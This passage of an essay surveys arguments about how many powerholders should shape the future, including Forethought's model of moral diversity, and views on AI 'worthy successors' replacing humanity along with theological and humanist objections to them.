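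In the Palladium essay, Tivy expects AGI to cause human extinction if it works, but also expects minds to keep reproducing after we are gone. Tivy argues that no mind can calculate which values will succeed in a changing world, so each has to produce children that differ from it and see how they do. This argument supports making agents that vary, but not making a trillion identical ones.

### How many powerholders would be best

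*The value of moral diversity* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, judges plurality by its results. It asks how many powerholders, the people who collectively control the future, would give the future the best chance of going well. Its model assumes that any two powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen humans.

In the main version of the model, powerholders come in three types. Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, and the model assumes they are right. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched empty space. Easygoers, by far the largest group, want a pleasant Milky Way and care little about the rest. In the discussion of *There are two moral worldviews*, one participant expects a similar division, because people with cosmic ambitions are more willing to wait for resources.

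After an auction, the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value, or almost none of it if there are neither.

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The chance that N powerholders include at least one of either type is 1 − 0.9998ᴺ. When they do, bodhisattvas get half the resources on average, so the expected value is half that chance. Forethought also considers destroyers, who would ruin everything if they could, for instance by setting off a physical reaction that destroys the universe. The last column assumes that one person in a million is a destroyer and that a single one reduces the value to zero.

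| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 42.8% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 18.4% |

Without destroyers, adding powerholders never hurts, but it stops helping once the group almost certainly includes some bodhisattvas or rivals. With destroyers, the best number of powerholders is about 26,500. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, and the best number varies only from about 5,500 to about 50,000 across that range. But Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage alone.

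The share of people who are bodhisattvas is even less certain. Forethought estimates it by multiplying guesses about what share of people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, reflect in the right way and start from the right intuitions. The answer could be anything from one person in four to one in a million.

Having more powerholders can also make better deals possible. Suppose everyone has a favorite project and values money spent on one shared cause at 1 percent of money spent on their own project. Nobody would fund the cause alone. But if two hundred people each contribute a dollar, each gets the equivalent of $2 spent on their own project, so everyone gains. Fifty people would be too few, because each would get the equivalent of only 50 cents. If people value the shared cause at a fraction m of their own project, the deal needs at least 1/m people. Forethought guesses that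 m lies between one-millionth and 1, with each power of ten equally likely, so a thousand powerholders would be enough half the time.

Each person would gain even more by keeping their dollar while the others paid, so someone has to enforce the deal. A footnote about smaller deals illustrates this with ten people from ten countries, who each most want copies of themselves. They value national glory 80 percent as much, and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) 11 percent as much. Together, they fund hedonium. Forethought says that with two people from each country, each pair would prefer to fund national glory. But by the same arithmetic, hedonium would be worth 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 to each person if all twenty paid for it, while national glory funded by a pair would be worth only 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The pairs would fund national glory only if nobody could enforce the larger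 deal.

Powerholders might also improve each other's values by arguing, whereas a dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious objection. Forethought thinks ten to a hundred equals would provide most of this benefit. It might take up to 10,000 powerholders to reach rare but important moral insights.

Together, these models put the optimal number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. Forethought thinks the real optimum is probably higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of people who seize it to be worse than average. It concludes that a coup by a few people is a much greater danger than inequality that leaves power with many thousands.

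In the model, extra agents have no value in themselves. Spreading power helps because it reduces the risk of trusting the wrong person. If 10,000 powerholders were copies of only ten people, they would be expected to achieve 0.1 percent of the possible value instead of 43 percent. If we knew that someone was a bodhisattva, it would be best to give that person all the power, which would achieve twice as much as dividing it among even a million people. The number of agents is a separate matter from the number of powerholders, since even a lone bodhisattva would fill the universe with agents.

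### Worthy successors

Some people want to hand the future to AI. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing company, wants people to build a "worthy successor". In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes his definition of this as "an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive" and consequently more moral value than all of humanity. About a hundred people attended a symposium on the idea in 2025. According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella wants an intelligence so wise that you would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself".

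Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a later symposium in New York whose guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A biologist there wanted humans to merge with AI, though only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, because AIs that had learned from human writing would carry on the human spirit. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that the few people who hold such beliefs have great influence.

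Faggella's definition describes a single entity and ranks it by its abilities. In New York he spoke instead about consciousness, which he compared to a flame that humanity carries and that AI might carry much further. A single agent with one vast, joyful mind could satisfy both descriptions. A trillion brilliant AIs that felt nothing might satisfy the definition but would extinguish consciousness, while a trillion happy minds no cleverer than ours would spread it without being the superior entity he describes. Faggella seems to want something greater than humanity and more consciousness, and to care about the number of agents only if it helps achieve them.

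Some guests on Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, picture a successor made up of many agents. His interview with Carlsmith is titled *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, and in another episode the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discusses a "primordial soup" of AGI minds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander writes that he would more readily accept AI successors if they were "clearly multiple distinct individuals". He isn't sure that millions of instances of one model would qualify, since they might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

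Others care less about what the successor is like. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, and describes it as faith in the universe's drive toward greater intelligence. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls succession inevitable and says we shouldn't resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. But succession could be inevitable and still be bad, and the same objection applies to Tivy's argument about singletons.

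*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests a psychological explanation for the appeal of these ideas. People who build a technology they believe could end humanity feel a painful conflict, which they can ease by believing that the ending would be good and that they are its heroes. This may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

### Whether humans are enough

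In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, the theologian Dorobantu (2021) criticizes two older versions of the idea. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines and fill the universe with intelligence. The scientist James Lovelock expected AIs to replace us gradually, perhaps after keeping us as pets, and turn all matter into information. In both versions, humanity's importance lies in what it helps to bring into the world.

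Dorobantu doubts that the universe is directed toward producing intelligence, because if it were, older civilizations should already have filled it, and we see no sign of them. Kurzweil and Lovelock answer that we are the first, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the universe produced intelligence readily. Dorobantu also asks what purpose a universe saturated with intelligence would serve.

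In Christianity as Dorobantu presents it, the universe wakes up so that its creatures can enter a loving relationship with God. Humans can already do that, and God became one of them, so despite their limits they are "in a way enough". Adelstein's God never has a reason to stop creating people, whereas on Dorobantu's account the universe needs no further species to fulfill its purpose. For Christians, at least, this undercuts the claim that the universe needs AI successors, but it doesn't show that God would object to AIs that could also know him.

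Dorobantu's other objections don't require belief in God. If spreading intelligence is the ultimate goal, a person matters only for contributing to it, and anyone who refuses to augment themselves may look evil. Highly capable machines might also feel nothing. Faggella's definition bases moral value on ability, so it gives little protection against wrongly valuing such machines. There might be no people left by the time the mistake was discovered.

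Vox gives a humanist reply that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A commenter on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that if you go further and name the quality that makes humans valuable, some other being might have more of it, and replacing us might then be best. The humanist reply avoids this problem because it doesn't rank humans against other beings on one scale. But AIs could also say that they are valuable to themselves, so the reply works better as a reason for humans to survive than as a reason for AIs not to exist. Vox adds that humans have always changed, so humanists can't simply defend the species as it is now.

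Much of the conflict would disappear if successors joined humans instead of replacing them. If the successors left the Sun and its planets to humanity, they would give up only one of the ten trillion stars in the supercluster. That would be almost no loss, whether they wanted more agents, greater ones or more consciousness. But replacing humans would begin by removing eight billion agents. A successionist who accepts human extinction therefore needs a further reason for it, such as a belief that humans would try to stop their successors from leaving.

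Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should protect it from extinction. If a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus brought us close to extinction, they would consider a successor to preserve what is valuable about humans and pass it on.
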